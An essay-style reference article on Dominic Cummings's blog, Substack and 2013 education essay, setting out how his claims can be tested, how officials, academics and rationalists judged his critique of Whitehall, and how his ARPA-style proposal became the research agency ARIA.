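# Dominic Cummings's blog and Substack: reception, critics and track record

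## What Cummings published and how its claims can be tested

Dominic Cummings is a British political adviser and writer who has published long essays on government, science, education and technology since 2013. He began working for the Conservative politician Michael Gove in 2007 and was his special adviser at the Department for Education from 2011 to January 2014. Special advisers are political appointees who work alongside permanent civil servants. In 2015 and 2016 Cummings directed Vote Leave, the official campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. According to his *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry* (2023), he entered 10 Downing Street with Boris Johnson on 24 July 2019 and in effect left on 13 November 2020. The press usually called him Johnson's chief adviser or chief of staff. He gives his title as Adviser to the Prime Minister, and adds that even a chief of staff in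 No10 cannot hire or fire an official. Since 2021 he has written a newsletter on Substack, where writers can charge their readers.

By the time he reached Downing Street, Cummings had published hundreds of pages on how he thought the British state failed and what he would put in its place. Readers who find foresight in those pages and readers who find bluster can both quote him in support. This is partly because he makes several kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph, and they can't all be tested the same way.

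### The essay, the blog and the newsletter

The longest single piece is "Some Thoughts on Education and Political Priorities". Cummings wrote it in August 2013, while he still worked for Gove, and the Guardian published it on the night of 11 October (Channel 4, 2013). Press accounts put its length between 237 and 250 pages. Bald (2013) gave the lower figure in *The impulsiveness of Dominic Cummings* and compared the essay to an answer to the exam question "Write down everything you know".

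Its subject is what Cummings calls an "Odyssean" education, a term he took from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. He wanted courses, mainly for people aged 15 to 25, that combine mathematics and natural science with the social sciences and humanities, and add practical training in running complex projects. The syllabus covers seven broad fields, from mathematics and complexity, through energy, computing and biological engineering, to political economy and avoiding catastrophes. Graduates would be "synthesisers", people with a crude but usable grasp of how the big problems connect.

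Cummings's syllabus responds to what he saw as the poor training of the people who govern. He wrote that fewer than one in ten school leavers each year had formal training in exponential functions, the normal distribution and conditional probability, and that almost nobody with real scientific training held power. Bald cites Cummings's statistic that 60 per cent of MPs could not give the probability of tossing two heads in a row, which is one in four. Cummings blamed Oxford's degree in philosophy, politics and economics in particular, and suggested alternatives that included ancient and modern history, the subject of his own degree. In the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2021), he told MPs that he was himself "not a technical person" and that much of the epidemic modelling in early 2020 had gone over his head.

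After he left the education department, Cummings began writing posts about Whitehall, meaning the civil service and the central departments it staffs. The best known, "The Hollow Men II" (October 2014), mixes theory with stories from his time in office. He wrote that on his first day officials knocked on the door about every half hour to report a new mistake, including the accidental closure of an institution because someone forgot to renew a contract. He said Whitehall was full of able people but that its system promoted the wrong ones.

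Cummings's later series, "Unrecognised simplicities of effective action", examined successful organisations. *The unrecognised simplicities of effective action #2* (2017) covers the Apollo programme and George Mueller, the manager who reorganised NASA's effort to reach the moon. Mueller replaced monthly updates with daily ones, cut the top management council from 14 people to 4, and tested whole rockets at once instead of stage by stage, as his predecessors had. In a companion post of June 2017, Cummings turned these lessons into rules for government. One reader's digest of that post, *Communication as the lifeblood of complex projects* (2017), begins with the rule that everyone in a large organisation should understand as much as possible about its goals and plans. In another essay, Cummings drew similar lessons from ARPA, the American defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet,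 and PARC, the Xerox laboratory in California. *The World According to Dominic Cummings*, a summary written for the rationalist community around the website LessWrong, says he thinks most organisations do the opposite of what these teams did "in the name of efficiency".

On 2 January 2020, three weeks after Johnson won a general election, Cummings advertised on his blog for data scientists, project managers, policy experts and "assorted weirdos". The post included a list of academic papers for applicants to read. The Observer columnist John Naughton, in *Cummings: long on ideas, short on strategy*, connected the post with a slogan that had puzzled Cummings's new colleagues, "Get Brexit done, then Arpa". The advertisement drew wide, mostly startled coverage.

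Cummings started the Substack in 2021, with a free version and a paid one at £10 a month. It is still running, and on 31 May 2026 he sent paying subscribers *People, Ideas, Machines XVI* (2026), on what Britain could learn from Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore. His tone has changed. Merrick (2025), in *The rage of Dominic Cummings*, reread the 2013 essay and was struck by how timid it now looked, because Cummings wrote then about education, risk and reform and now writes about crisis. He now favours the phrase "regime change", meaning the replacement of the people and institutions that run the state as well as its elected leaders. In *Westminster must fall* (2025), the edited text of a lecture at Oxford, he called the parties, Whitehall, the old media, the universities and the courts a single regime that "has become cancerous".

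### The argument underneath

Cummings makes the same argument throughout his work, though his tone changes, and "The Hollow Men II" sets it out most fully. Food, medicine, finance and communications now depend on dense networks in which a small shock can spread a long way. Technology makes the shocks bigger and faster, and it lets smaller groups cause them. Science and markets cope with this complexity tolerably well because both expose error. Other laboratories repeat an experiment, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. Cummings thinks government has no comparable way to expose error. He thinks it picks leaders for other skills, trains them badly and lets them repeat their mistakes, so the dangers increasingly outgrow the competence of the people in charge. He borrows the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for the result, "a combustible mixture of ignorance and power". He wants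 to train leaders differently, give hard problems to small and very able teams, and build institutions that find and fix their own errors.

Even if governments correct errors slowly, it doesn't follow that the methods of Apollo would speed them up. Mueller had one goal, and everybody could see whether he had met it, whereas a welfare system has many goals that voters disagree about. Cummings maintains that the principles carry over to government, politics and campaigns, and much of the argument about his work is over whether they do. The legal commentator David Allen Green quotes his claim and disagrees with it in *The departure of Dominic Cummings* (2020).

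### Four kinds of claim

Merrick finds it hard to tell Cummings's terrified warnings from "gleeful rallying cries". Sorting the claims by what would confirm or refute them makes the record easier to check, though it does not establish Cummings's motives.

A diagnosis is a claim about what is wrong with an institution. A typical one, from "The Hollow Men II", is that Whitehall promotes weak people to its most senior posts while the best of the younger ones leave. Evidence for it could come from figures on who leaves and who is promoted, or from auditors or inquiries with no stake in the dispute. Cummings's own stories are some evidence, but they come from one department over three years, and he wrote that the department had improved since early 2011 and had replaced all but one of its senior people. The diagnosis would be weaker if large companies failed in the same way and as often, because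 the fault would then lie in size rather than in Whitehall. Cummings himself put at the head of his witness statement Mueller's observation that the same problems recur in almost every programme, whether government or industry runs it.

Some diagnoses have to be restated in literal terms before anyone can test them. The metaphor "cancerous", for example, might mean that failing institutions damage the healthy ones around them, which a researcher could investigate, or it might only express disgust.

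Proposals are claims that somebody should do something. In his 2013 essay, Cummings proposed, among much else, a British DARPA (the later name of ARPA). It is easy to check whether a proposal was adopted, and this one was, in some form, when the government announced a research funder called ARIA in 2021. Results are harder to assess because they take years to appear, and judging them requires guessing what the same money would have done elsewhere. Failure to be adopted is weak evidence that a proposal lacked merit. In January 2020 Cummings tried to move the whole No10 staff into a new office layout and, as he told MPs, "completely lost the argument". That is evidence about his influence, but nobody found out whether the layout would have helped.

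In his warnings, Cummings says that people are neglecting a danger but gives no date or probability. He wrote in 2013 that a continuation of traditional politics "could kill billions". A decade without such a disaster would not refute this, because he said only that it could happen. An outsider can check whether governments were spending money and attention on the danger at the time, and whether specialists thought it was enough. If the disaster does happen, the credit he deserves depends on how specific his warning was and how many other people were giving it. It also depends on how many other dangers he warned of, since one correct warning out of twenty would be weak evidence of foresight.

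A forecast names an event and a time, so anyone can later check it. Cummings came close to making one in October 2014, when he wrote that whatever the outcome of the next election, No10 would "hurtle from crisis to crisis" and the civil service would waste billions. Many crises followed the May 2015 election, but he had set no threshold for a crisis, and it is hard to imagine any British government in recent decades under which even a hostile reader would have judged the sentence wrong. He could have made a clear forecast by writing that the winner of that election would be out of office before the next one was due. That would have been correct, since David Cameron resigned in June 2016.

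He has made more specific forecasts, though not always in print. He told MPs in 2021 that in the spring of 2020 he had been "extremely confident" that Donald Trump would turn the theory of a laboratory leak in Wuhan into a massive issue in that year's presidential election. The forecast had an event, a deadline and a level of confidence, but the public learned of it only when Cummings said it had been "completely wrong".

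### Why the usual score rarely applies

Researchers who study forecasting have a standard way to grade forecasts, the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The forecaster states a probability, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the square of the difference between the two numbers, so lower is better. An 80 per cent forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25, which makes that a useful mark to beat. Squaring the difference makes confident mistakes score much worse. Over many questions, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they really believe.

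Cummings knows this literature well and did much to publicise it in Westminster. In his 2013 essay, he called for leaders who could succeed in the Good Judgement Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament. The Labour peer Andrew Adonis admitted in *Superforecasting can be a tremendously useful tool* that he had never heard of "superforecasting" until one of Cummings's recruits arrived in No10.

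Cummings's own essays, however, seldom contain probabilities, so they usually cannot be scored this way. A reader can supply a probability, but the score then depends on the number chosen. If "extremely confident" meant 80 per cent, the forecast about Trump scores 0.64; if it meant 99 per cent, it scores 0.98. The measure is informative mainly as an average over many forecasts, preferably on questions that other people answered at the same time, since some questions are far easier than others. Counting hits and misses is a poor substitute because it gives safe and bold predictions the same credit.

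### Obstacles to a fair count

Even a simple count needs a complete list of claims, which the paywall makes hard to assemble, and anyone who scores only the free posts is using a sample that Cummings chose. Naughton, in *Want to read Dominic Cummings's innermost thoughts?*, complained that the free posts were often teasers for the paid ones. In *Why I went to No10 in summer 2019* (2021), Cummings told journalists that he would invoice their bosses if they posted large chunks of the text. The Covid inquiry's evidence copy of that post runs to two printed pages and stops at the invitation to start a free trial.

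The length of Cummings's writing also makes his claims hard to assess. He told MPs that he had written "tens of thousands of words" about problems such as pandemics, and his inquiry statement alone is more than a hundred pages long. Few people will read it all, so most assessments rest on excerpts that an admirer or an opponent selected. In so much writing, some sentences will also match later events by luck.

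Testing Cummings's claims also means separating them from other people's, because he quotes constantly and at length. His inquiry statement opens with a line from *War and Peace* about a war that everybody expected and nobody had prepared for, and he uses it again in *Heart of Power* (2025), a text on the workings of No10. The Tolstoy line causes no confusion, but long extracts from specialists do, because a reader may credit Cummings with a warning that he passed on. Passing on a good warning early takes a different skill from working it out.

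Posts can also change after publication. Cummings labelled the July 2021 post a draft that he might update. Full Fact's *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited to explicitly mention a coronavirus* used archived copies to show that he had earlier added a passage on a coronavirus to a 2019 post about pandemics, apparently on 14 April 2020. A test of any claim should therefore use only the wording preserved in a dated copy.

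The last difficulty is memory. Writers who say "as predicted" rarely list their failed predictions. In a post excerpted in *Real expertise versus bogus expertise*, Cummings refers to the "predicted abject failure" of the Westminster machinery in the Brexit negotiations, but doesn't count his other predictions. He is more open about his mistakes in his inquiry statement, which has a section headed "My worst errors". He also warned the inquiry that later discussion lays new memories over the original ones, so he could not always separate what he remembered of 2020 from what he had learned since. His readers have the same trouble. On the Substack, Cummings describes a standard course of collapse from "slow rot" through "elite blindness" to a fast crisis. Because this formula has no dates, it will seem to fit whichever crisis comes next. The best protection is to copy the claims from archived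 pages and decide what would count as a miss before looking at what happened.

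## How officials, journalists, academics and rationalists judged his account of government

Many of the people who know Whitehall best accept much of Cummings's diagnosis of its problems, as do several of his most persistent critics, but far fewer accept his remedies.

His January 2020 advertisement for "assorted weirdos" drew mockery and support. Naughton wrote in *Cummings: long on ideas, short on strategy* that no government had issued a wackier job proposal since the emperor Caligula made his horse a consul. Jennifer Dixon's *Cummings, Cognitive Bias, and the NHS* focused more on the rest of the blog than on the advertisement, and called the blog a "must-read" for its clues to how a powerful adviser thought. People who had worked on reforming government mostly debated the substance rather than the jokes.

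### An old diagnosis

In *Reforming the civil service needs more than a smart Dominic Cummings blogpost*, Catherine Haddon of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged his critique correct in many areas but had doubts about how reform would be carried out. She argued that changing how departments hire, pay and train people takes a plan, a senior minister to lead it, allies among officials and a prime minister who stays interested. She warned that a political crisis or a major world event would push the subject aside, as the pandemic did within three months.

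Paul Shetler, a former chief digital officer at the Ministry of Justice, agreed with Cummings more warmly in Computer Weekly's *The UK civil service is broken and needs reform*. He wrote that the easiest career for an ambitious official is as a "content-free" generalist who moves on before learning what a department does and pays consultants to do the thinking. Matt Jukes, who writes about digital government, had objected that the advertisement ignored how messy the government's data was. Shetler thought the mess showed how badly earlier digital reforms had failed. Both could be right, because bad data is a sign of a failing institution and also limits what a few data scientists in No10 can do about it.

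In May 2021 Cummings gave MPs seven hours of evidence about the pandemic. Within days, Maddox and Thomas (2021) used it as the starting point for ten reforms of their own in *The answers to Dominic Cummings's critique*. The Institute for Government, which published their report, judged that he had "rightly identified the need for reform – but was short on prescription".

Labour ministers later made similar complaints. The journalist James O'Malley wrote in *The government should stop worrying about the Daily Mail Test* (2025) that "basically everyone thinks that Dominic Cummings was right". He cited the prime minister, Keir Starmer, who had said too many people in Whitehall were comfortable in a "tepid bath of managed decline", and the minister in charge of reform, Pat McFadden, who wanted a state "more like a start-up". In January 2026 McFadden's successor, Darren Jones, announced changes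 to civil service bonuses and performance that, according to the New Statesman (2026), "echo the critiques put by Dominic Cummings". Ministers who are struggling to deliver have a motive to blame their officials, which weakens these remarks as evidence for Cummings's account. Jones himself said that civil servants had too often been "scapegoats for political failure".

The better evidence comes from people with no stake in Cummings's reputation, who made the same complaints long before him. In 1968 Lord Fulton, who chaired an official committee on the civil service, complained that key officials rarely stayed in a job longer than two or three years, and he wanted more specialists and fewer generalists. According to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2024*, at least five government plans since then have recommended hiring more people from outside, and governments have made seven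 commitments since 1988 to increase secondments. The think-tank study *Breaking down the barriers*, summarised on Wired-Gov, drew on interviews with 27 former ministers, senior officials and advisers and described a "remarkable consensus" about Whitehall's main flaws.

This agreement makes the shared part of the diagnosis hard to dismiss: officials change jobs too often, specialists have too little influence and outsiders struggle to get in. It gives much less support to Cummings's more distinctive views. He has called the permanent civil service "an idea for the history books", whereas the Institute for Government regards appointment on merit, without patronage, as "a precious inheritance". He went further in October 2026, when he told a House of Lords committee that the independent civil service was a "fake charade" and asked why Britain could not return to the system it had before the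 19th-century reforms, as reported in The Irish Times' *Dominic Cummings stuns peers with rant about Britain’s ‘duff’ political system* (2026). Hardly anyone who shares his complaints about staff turnover wants to return to that system.

### What the remedies leave out

Geoff Mulgan ran the government's Strategy Unit in the early 2000s, when it had about 150 people at its peak, half of them from outside government. He was therefore "less hostile than most" to Cummings's call for misfits, and thought a bureaucracy needs a steady supply of heretics. But he wrote in *Reforming Whitehall* that he was disappointed to find no new ideas in Cummings's proposals. He said earlier governments had already used or explored all of them, including "red teams", groups that look for flaws in a plan before it is carried out.

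Mulgan had four objections. First, he argued that many of the state's errors come from politicians. He said Britain has too many ministers, that they get no training, and that many hold a post for barely a year, which is about how long a clever minister needs to learn it. Second, he argued that changes imposed from the top rarely last unless the people below support them, and that this is even more true in schools and hospitals than in Whitehall. Third, he thought Cummings held a "clever chaps" theory of change, in which a few brilliant people at the centre transform a country without having run anything. Fourth, he thought Cummings's plans took no account of earlier attempts to bring new skills into Whitehall, and so repeated the failure to learn that Cummings condemned.

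The objection that Cummings neglects practical experience is a little unfair, because his heroes include managers such as George Mueller of NASA and he advertised for project managers. The objection is stronger for public services, since little in his writing draws on people who have run schools or police forces. Cummings does write about history, but Mulgan's complaint was that he overlooks earlier British governments' attempts at much the same things.

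Sam Freedman, who worked with Cummings on education policy, argued in *Dominic Cummings wanted to rewire the British state* that the problems Fulton identified persist partly because they suit ministers. Only one in ten of the junior ministers appointed in 2010 lasted the whole parliament, and Freedman argued that ministers with so little time do not want a civil service built for slow, expert policymaking. He added that no policy he or Cummings worked on at the education department had a proper evaluation, such as a randomised trial, because ministers introduced each one nationally without a pilot. He would start by constraining ministers, for example by requiring a pilot and an independent evaluation for every policy except emergency ones.

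Freedman also wrote that Cummings's favourite successes come either from the American military, like the Manhattan Project and DARPA, or from one-party states such as Singapore and China. He said they were long, technical programmes with little public scrutiny, in which politicians mainly provide the money, and that none was a major social reform. This is too sweeping. Apollo was a civilian programme, PARC belonged to a company, and Singapore carried out large social reforms, including mass public housing, though under a party that has governed without a break since 1959. But Freedman's underlying doubt still stands, because none of the cases shows the methods working on a problem like welfare or schooling in a democracy where power changes hands, and British ministers spend much of their time on such problems.

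Just over a year later, Freedman (2022), in *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong*, traced the disagreement to their time together. Cummings wanted to free academies, which are state schools outside local authority control, from nearly all regulation and judge them by exam results. He also wanted to scrap every GCSE, the exams taken at 16, except English and maths. Freedman expected schools to respond by teaching little else. He thought Cummings saw how rules hold back the best people but overlooked the harm they prevent the worst from doing. Freedman applied the same reasoning to the emergency purchase of protective equipment in 2020. He believed Cummings had tried to override procedure in good faith, but that procurement rules exist because some people act in bad faith. Whether a particular rule is worthwhile depends on how much good work it blocks and how much abuse it stops, and neither man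 offered measurements of either.

### Why so little changed

The charge that Cummings offered few prescriptions needs some qualification. In June 2021, seven months after he left, the government published a Declaration on Government Reform. Johnstone (2021), in *Dom versus Declaration*, compared it with what Cummings had been saying since 2014 and found many matches, including promises to open all senior posts to outside applicants by default, give ministers more sight of senior appointments, use red teams and put data at the centre of decisions. The matches show that Cummings had specific measures in mind, and that some were ordinary enough for the head of the civil service to endorse. They do not establish that he influenced the declaration, because others had recommended several of these measures for decades.

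Formal adoption led to few results. The government had completed 8 of the Declaration's 30 priority actions after a year, according to Policy Exchange's *Reform of Government* (2022). Reviewing the whole parliament, the Institute for Government wrote that Cummings and Michael Gove had grand plans and, with a majority of 80, the political capital to carry them out, yet made little progress. It accepted the pandemic as a "legitimate justification" for this in 2020 and 2021, but added that Cummings's "adversarial style made enemies instead of allies". Haddon had noted this danger in the case of Fulton, who had the prime minister's support but made his reforms harder to sell by describing officials as amateurs.

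Some also distrusted his purposes. The Institute for Government's *Reform of the centre* (2020) welcomed many of his and Gove's proposals, but warned that reform could become cover for replacing impartial officials with ideological allies.

Cummings has a reasonable defence. He had a parliamentary majority for about three months before the epidemic took over, and he lost his post in November 2020. He told MPs that officials controlled hiring and firing in departments, although ministers were nominally in charge. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that No10 had no system for sharing files when he arrived in 2019, and that two parts of what he called the "deep state" then argued for months over whether Microsoft Teams or Google Docs was more open to Chinese and Russian interception. By his account, his team eventually forced a decision and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, built something.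 He also set up a data science team in No10, which he said had "made a huge difference" by September 2020.

The failure of reform can therefore be cited as proof that Whitehall defeats reformers or that Cummings was a bad one. The Declaration helps to decide between these explanations. Gove wrote it with the cabinet secretary, Simon Case, after Cummings had gone, and Maddox and Thomas hoped that the reforms would have a better chance of lasting with less antagonism. The reforms stalled anyway. Cummings may have soured relations before Gove and Case began, but his manner can't be the whole explanation, because politer reformers before and after him also achieved little. Mulgan and Freedman's explanation, that politicians lose interest or lose their jobs, fits more of the cases.

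### Style and politics

Critics complain about the vagueness of Cummings's prose as well as its length. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) found it hard to work out what he believed, and contrasted his vague thinking with his readiness to call other people "thick as mince". The New Statesman (2025), however, called his programme "remarkably precise, but limited". Both descriptions fit parts of his work, since he can be exact about a hiring rule or an office layout but is much less exact about what kind of country should result.

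Academics have tended to find the ideas familiar. The intellectual historian Stefan Collini, whom Merrick quotes, described the 2013 essay on education as "CP Snow on speed". Snow was a chemist, novelist and civil servant who argued in a 1959 lecture on the "two cultures" that Britain's elite was scientifically illiterate. A reviewer on the University of Bath policy blog independently made the same comparison, and said Cummings had merely replaced Snow's literary intellectuals with politicians and bureaucrats. Republishing the review some years later, he added that he had been "too generous to Cummings". The comparison with Snow counts against treating the essay's argument as new, though an unoriginal argument can still be right, as the case of Fulton shows.

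Merrick's objection is more serious because it concerns how Cummings's writing has changed. In 2013 Cummings hoped that science and markets could let nine-tenths of about ten billion people live in prosperity and peace. By 2025 he was writing that people in the intelligence services and special forces were discussing the potential for serious violence in Britain, including "what would look like racial/ethnic mob/gang violence". His position on immigration had also changed. He recalled in 2023 that he had expected democratic control of immigration to "kill off extremism" and send Nigel Farage, then the leading anti-EU politician, into retirement. In July 2025 he wrote that the far-right activist Tommy Robinson had been "more right than 'the mainstream'" about grooming gangs. Merrick reports that Cummings had been meeting Farage since the previous winter.

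Merrick asks whether Cummings is a Cassandra or a cheerleader, someone who diagnoses disorder or someone who stands to gain from it. The quotations adequately show that Cummings's subject and tone changed. To show that he encouraged disorder, Merrick would need evidence about what readers came to believe or do, and he gives none. Readers also have little means of checking what Cummings says about private conversations among spies and soldiers. Merrick writes from the left and blames austerity and free-market economics for much of the decline Cummings describes, but he too finds it "hard to deny the truth in much of what he says" about the civil service and the political class.

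### Truth-seeking and manipulation

Many rationalists lived outside Britain and cared less about Whitehall than about whether someone who reasoned as they tried to could get anything done in politics. The 2021 LessWrong guide *Choice Writings of Dominic Cummings* gives four reasons to read him: he is "extremely committed to truth-seeking", though from an unusual angle; he has had a surprising amount of real-world success; he describes what government is actually like, which few insiders do; and he has powerful ideas about managing projects and repairing government. The guide recommends his long account of the referendum first and warns readers off the science summaries, which its intended audience would find "old-hat". One reader replied that the writing had greatly raised his estimate of what he could achieve in politics without "going completely crazy".

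Other readers objected that the guide had left out the obvious reason people avoid Cummings, which was Vote Leave. One argued that the campaign had harmed Britain and Europe, and that praising it meant promoting the "dark arts", a rationalist term for methods of persuasion that work equally well for true and false claims. A defender answered that all political campaigns mislead and that public health officials had done so during the pandemic, so it made little sense to single out Cummings. The objector still thought that a community that cares about honest reasoning should try to avoid the dark arts, whatever the other side does.

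The most useful reply distinguished seeking the truth from telling it. On this account, Vote Leave deserved credit for reviewing the research on what persuades voters, collecting data, changing its methods in response to the results and ignoring prominent allies who were wrong. A campaigner can do all that and still mislead the public, because manipulating voters also requires an accurate understanding of them. The distinction supports part of the guide's first reason but weakens the third, because readers of Cummings's stories about government depend on him to tell the truth as well as seek it, and they are also people he wants his blog to persuade.

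### The "Regime Change #2" debate

Cummings proposed his most radical remedy in September 2021 in "Regime Change #2", a post in which he asked Silicon Valley to prepare for the 2024 American presidential election. As Freedman summarises it, a small team with a budget under $3 million would choose a Republican candidate and work out how that person "could actually control the government" after winning. The team would work far from Washington and then disband. According to The Week's *Why Dominic Cummings wants to thwart a Donald Trump comeback*, the aim was to beat Trump in the primaries and elect a president who would abolish the Pentagon and much of the federal government.

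In the LessWrong discussion of *Regime Change #2*, several people found the diagnosis more convincing than the plan. One asked how an outsider could tell the plan from an authoritarian seizure of power. Cummings had written that the media portrays a conservative government in real control as "proto-fascist", and that "rule of law" had become a slogan for letting judges settle political questions. The commenter assumed Cummings was sincere but still objected that he was telling supporters the project would look like a power grab from outside. Supporters who accept this have already learned to dismiss the warnings they would need if their leader turned out to be dangerous.

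Another participant objected that Cummings regards recent leaders as hopeless, yet wants to give leaders more power. That makes sense only if the struggle for control selects better people or wise advisers end up in charge, the participant argued, and many strong leaders in history were neither wise nor well advised. Defenders replied that leaders look useless partly because they cannot act, and that an election is a sham if the winners can't govern. If winners could govern, they said, voters would see the results of bad policies and remove the people responsible.

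That defence holds only while voters can still remove them. An outsider could watch whether the president obeys court orders, holds elections on time, and asks Congress to replace the Defense Department, which Congress created by statute, rather than simply shutting it down. Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, Cummings's own models, both stood for re-election while in office. Some participants thought the plan owed more to Curtis Yarvin, an American writer who wants to replace democracy with a kind of monarchy, and Merrick also sees an overlap. Others answered that Yarvin wants the ruler to control institutions outside government as well, which Cummings had not proposed.

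The second dispute was about start-ups. Cummings wanted to replace old agencies with new public bodies that would close after about 15 years. A critic answered that start-ups do well as a group because most of them fail. When the social network MySpace stagnated, a hundred rivals competed to replace it and customers chose the winner. If a president replaces the Pentagon with one new organisation, there is no such contest, and most new organisations aren't good. The critic wrote that to copy the market "you need 100 successor Pentagons" and some way of making them compete.

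Defenders said some agencies are so bad that almost any successor would be an improvement. Critics doubted that many institutions are that bad. They compared replacing them to rewriting a large, old computer program from scratch, which usually goes wrong because nobody remembers everything the old program did. An army also has to keep working while its replacement learns the job.

The critics' objection follows from Cummings's own premise. If government, unlike a market, has no good way to expose error, then neither would a single new agency. A 15-year limit eventually gets rid of old organisations but does not help anyone choose a good one at the start. A government could try rival versions of services that it can run in several places at once, such as job centres or schools, and keep the better one, much as Freedman's pilots would. National defence, the example Cummings chose, is among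 the hardest services to test that way.

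## The science-funding proposal and what became of ARIA

Cummings came closer to getting what he asked for on science funding than on any other issue. Parliament created ARIA and freed it from many of the usual rules, and later governments raised its budget. He had wanted such an agency for years. Times Higher Education quotes his 2014 call for a "civilian version of Darpa" to seek breakthroughs in energy, quantum computing and other basic fields.

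Cummings told a House of Commons committee on 17 March 2021 that Boris Johnson came to his living room on the Sunday before becoming prime minister in 2019 and asked for help with Brexit. Cummings said he set four conditions: Johnson had to be "deadly serious" about getting Brexit done without a second referendum, double the science budget, create "some ARPA-like entity", and back him in changing how Whitehall and the Cabinet Office worked. By his account, Johnson said "Deal". Nobody else was in the room to confirm this, but the plan for the agency was in the Queen's Speech that October, less than three months after Cummings reached Downing Street.

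The government turned the second condition into a target of £22 billion a year by 2024–25. In February 2026 the former science minister George Freeman put the public science budget at £21 billion, so funding nearly reached the target, though late and after several years of high inflation.

### How ARPA worked, in his telling

Cummings's model is the ARPA of the 1960s, and in his account each step began with a person. The agency's director, Jack Ruina, found J. C. R. Licklider, who believed that people could work with computers directly and over a worldwide network. Licklider found Robert Taylor, who went to a later director's office, described a network linking research computers, and left with the money. James Phillips, a neuroscientist whom Cummings brought into No10 and who helped design ARIA, tells a similar story in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, in which a 20-minute conversation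 released about $1 million. ARPA didn't build its own laboratories, which Cummings thinks kept it from building an empire. He put the cost of all its early computing research at a few hundred million dollars over 15 years.

He drew some rules for funders from this. Individuals should choose what to fund, because a committee looking for consensus will never back something strange. They need time to find problems before anyone asks them to solve one. The goal can be as loose as Licklider's vision, without a deadline like Apollo's. The people in charge must have "good taste" in ideas and researchers.

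The last rule matters most, and Cummings had no method for meeting it. A new agency can copy ARPA's legal freedoms, but nobody has shown how to produce another funder like Licklider. Cummings told the MPs that ARPA veterans thought great funders were much rarer than Nobel prizewinners, and he called this scarcity the main bottleneck and the most likely way for a British agency to fail.

Ordinary funders rely on peer review, in which other specialists judge each application. An idea that one reviewer of five thinks brilliant and four think mad will usually lose to a proposal that all five find sound. Cummings argued that this favours small, safe steps and senior men who already run big laboratories. His main example was David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, who had asked his old funders whether they would support his early idea today and was told they would not. Cummings also said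 it had taken him 18 months to stop officials asking pure mathematicians to forecast the practical impact of their work, and that the requirement twice reappeared after they had deleted it.

Cummings overstated the case when he told the committee that the system could not fund anything whose output was not a paper. Kernohan, in *Dominic Cummings on ARIA and research funding*, pointed to the Oxford Covid vaccine, which came from an institute that received public research money. A weaker version of the complaint still holds. Grants can pay for a vaccine or software, but an applicant whose record consists of software may lose to one with a long list of papers. Cummings offered anecdotes rather than data on how often this happens.

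### Supporters and sceptics

The proposal won support even from some of Cummings's critics. City A.M.'s *Say what you will about Dominic Cummings, he's spot on about science funding* agreed with him on budgets and called the agency exciting, though "meagre" beside the American one. In The Spectator's *Is this Dominic Cummings' biggest legacy?*, Geoffrey Owen called it potentially the most important recent break in British science policy, because its chief executive could choose what to fund without direction from ministers. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research, also favoured autonomy and a flat structure. But in *ARIA, Dominic Cummings and science funding*, its policy officer, Tooze (2021), called the Bill "relatively threadbare" and recalled that MPs had described the agency as "a brand in search of a product".

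In October 2019 many academics feared that Cummings would bypass the existing funders or bend the system to his own interests, and James Wilsdon, a professor of research policy at Sheffield, warned against "dilettante tinkering by unelected advisers". The fear proved misplaced on the choice of subjects. Cummings told the committee that his views on what to fund had no real value and that he would refuse any role in the agency. But he did impose his view of how to fund science, and Wilsdon had asked what evidence supported it.

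A year later Wilsdon told Times Higher Education that the "mythology" around Cummings had "inhibited proper debate", and that it was still unclear whether the agency would pursue basic discoveries or help turn research into products. Phillips argues that the vagueness was deliberate. Nobody founding ARPA in the late 1950s would have asked it to create the personal computer industry, and if ministers already knew the right mission, they could give it to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder. That is a good reason to leave the agency's subject open, but it doesn't explain why ministers also left open the stage of research, which Wilsdon had raised.

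Kieron Flanagan of the University of Manchester saw no reason to suppose that what worked for one industry at one time would work for new technologies in general. Phillips can point to mRNA vaccines, which early DARPA funding helped to develop and which have nothing to do with computing. Kernohan questioned the history itself, arguing that ARPA in the 1960s focused mostly on counter-insurgency in Vietnam and regarded Licklider's work as a sideline of little value. Cummings could accept that and say that neglect gave Licklider his freedom. But this would not answer Freeman's objection that the Pentagon has a budget to buy what DARPA develops, while ARIA has no such customer.

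Terence Kealey makes the economic objection in *The problem with the Tory obsession with DARPA*. He argues that the supply of good researchers is limited, so a state that hires them takes them from industry, and that America got its computer revolution because cuts at ARPA sent talent to Xerox PARC. But his example can also support the case for state funding. Taylor had spent ARPA's money on computing research before he built up PARC's computing laboratory, so Xerox was hiring from a field the government had paid to create.

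The historian David Edgerton argued that the larger ambition of making Britain a science superpower was a delusion. Britain does a small share of the world's research, so most of the technology it uses will come from abroad whatever its own agencies invent. Cummings conceded part of this. He told MPs that Britain could not match American or Chinese spending "pound for pound", and the mission he drafted for the agency sought an advantage only in "some fields". The objection applies more strongly to the claim by Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, that success would mean "drastically transforming the future of the UK".

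### The agency Parliament created

ARIA opened in January 2023. Cummings's side of this comparison comes from his March 2021 evidence.

| | What Cummings asked for | What ARIA has |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A few hundred million pounds to start, perhaps £3–5 billion a year later | £800 million at first, then a budget rising to £400 million a year by 2030 |
| Control | A director and at most four trustees, with ministers nowhere near spending decisions | An executive team and a larger board; ministers appoint the chair but do not pick projects |
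| Choice of projects | Individuals place bets | Programme directors design and run programmes |
| Failure | About two-thirds of projects, probably more | A high tolerance of failure, written into its Act |
| Rules | Outside UKRI, with no Treasury business cases, procurement rules or civil service pay scales | Outside UKRI and exempt from freedom of information requests, but with audited accounts that go to Parliament |

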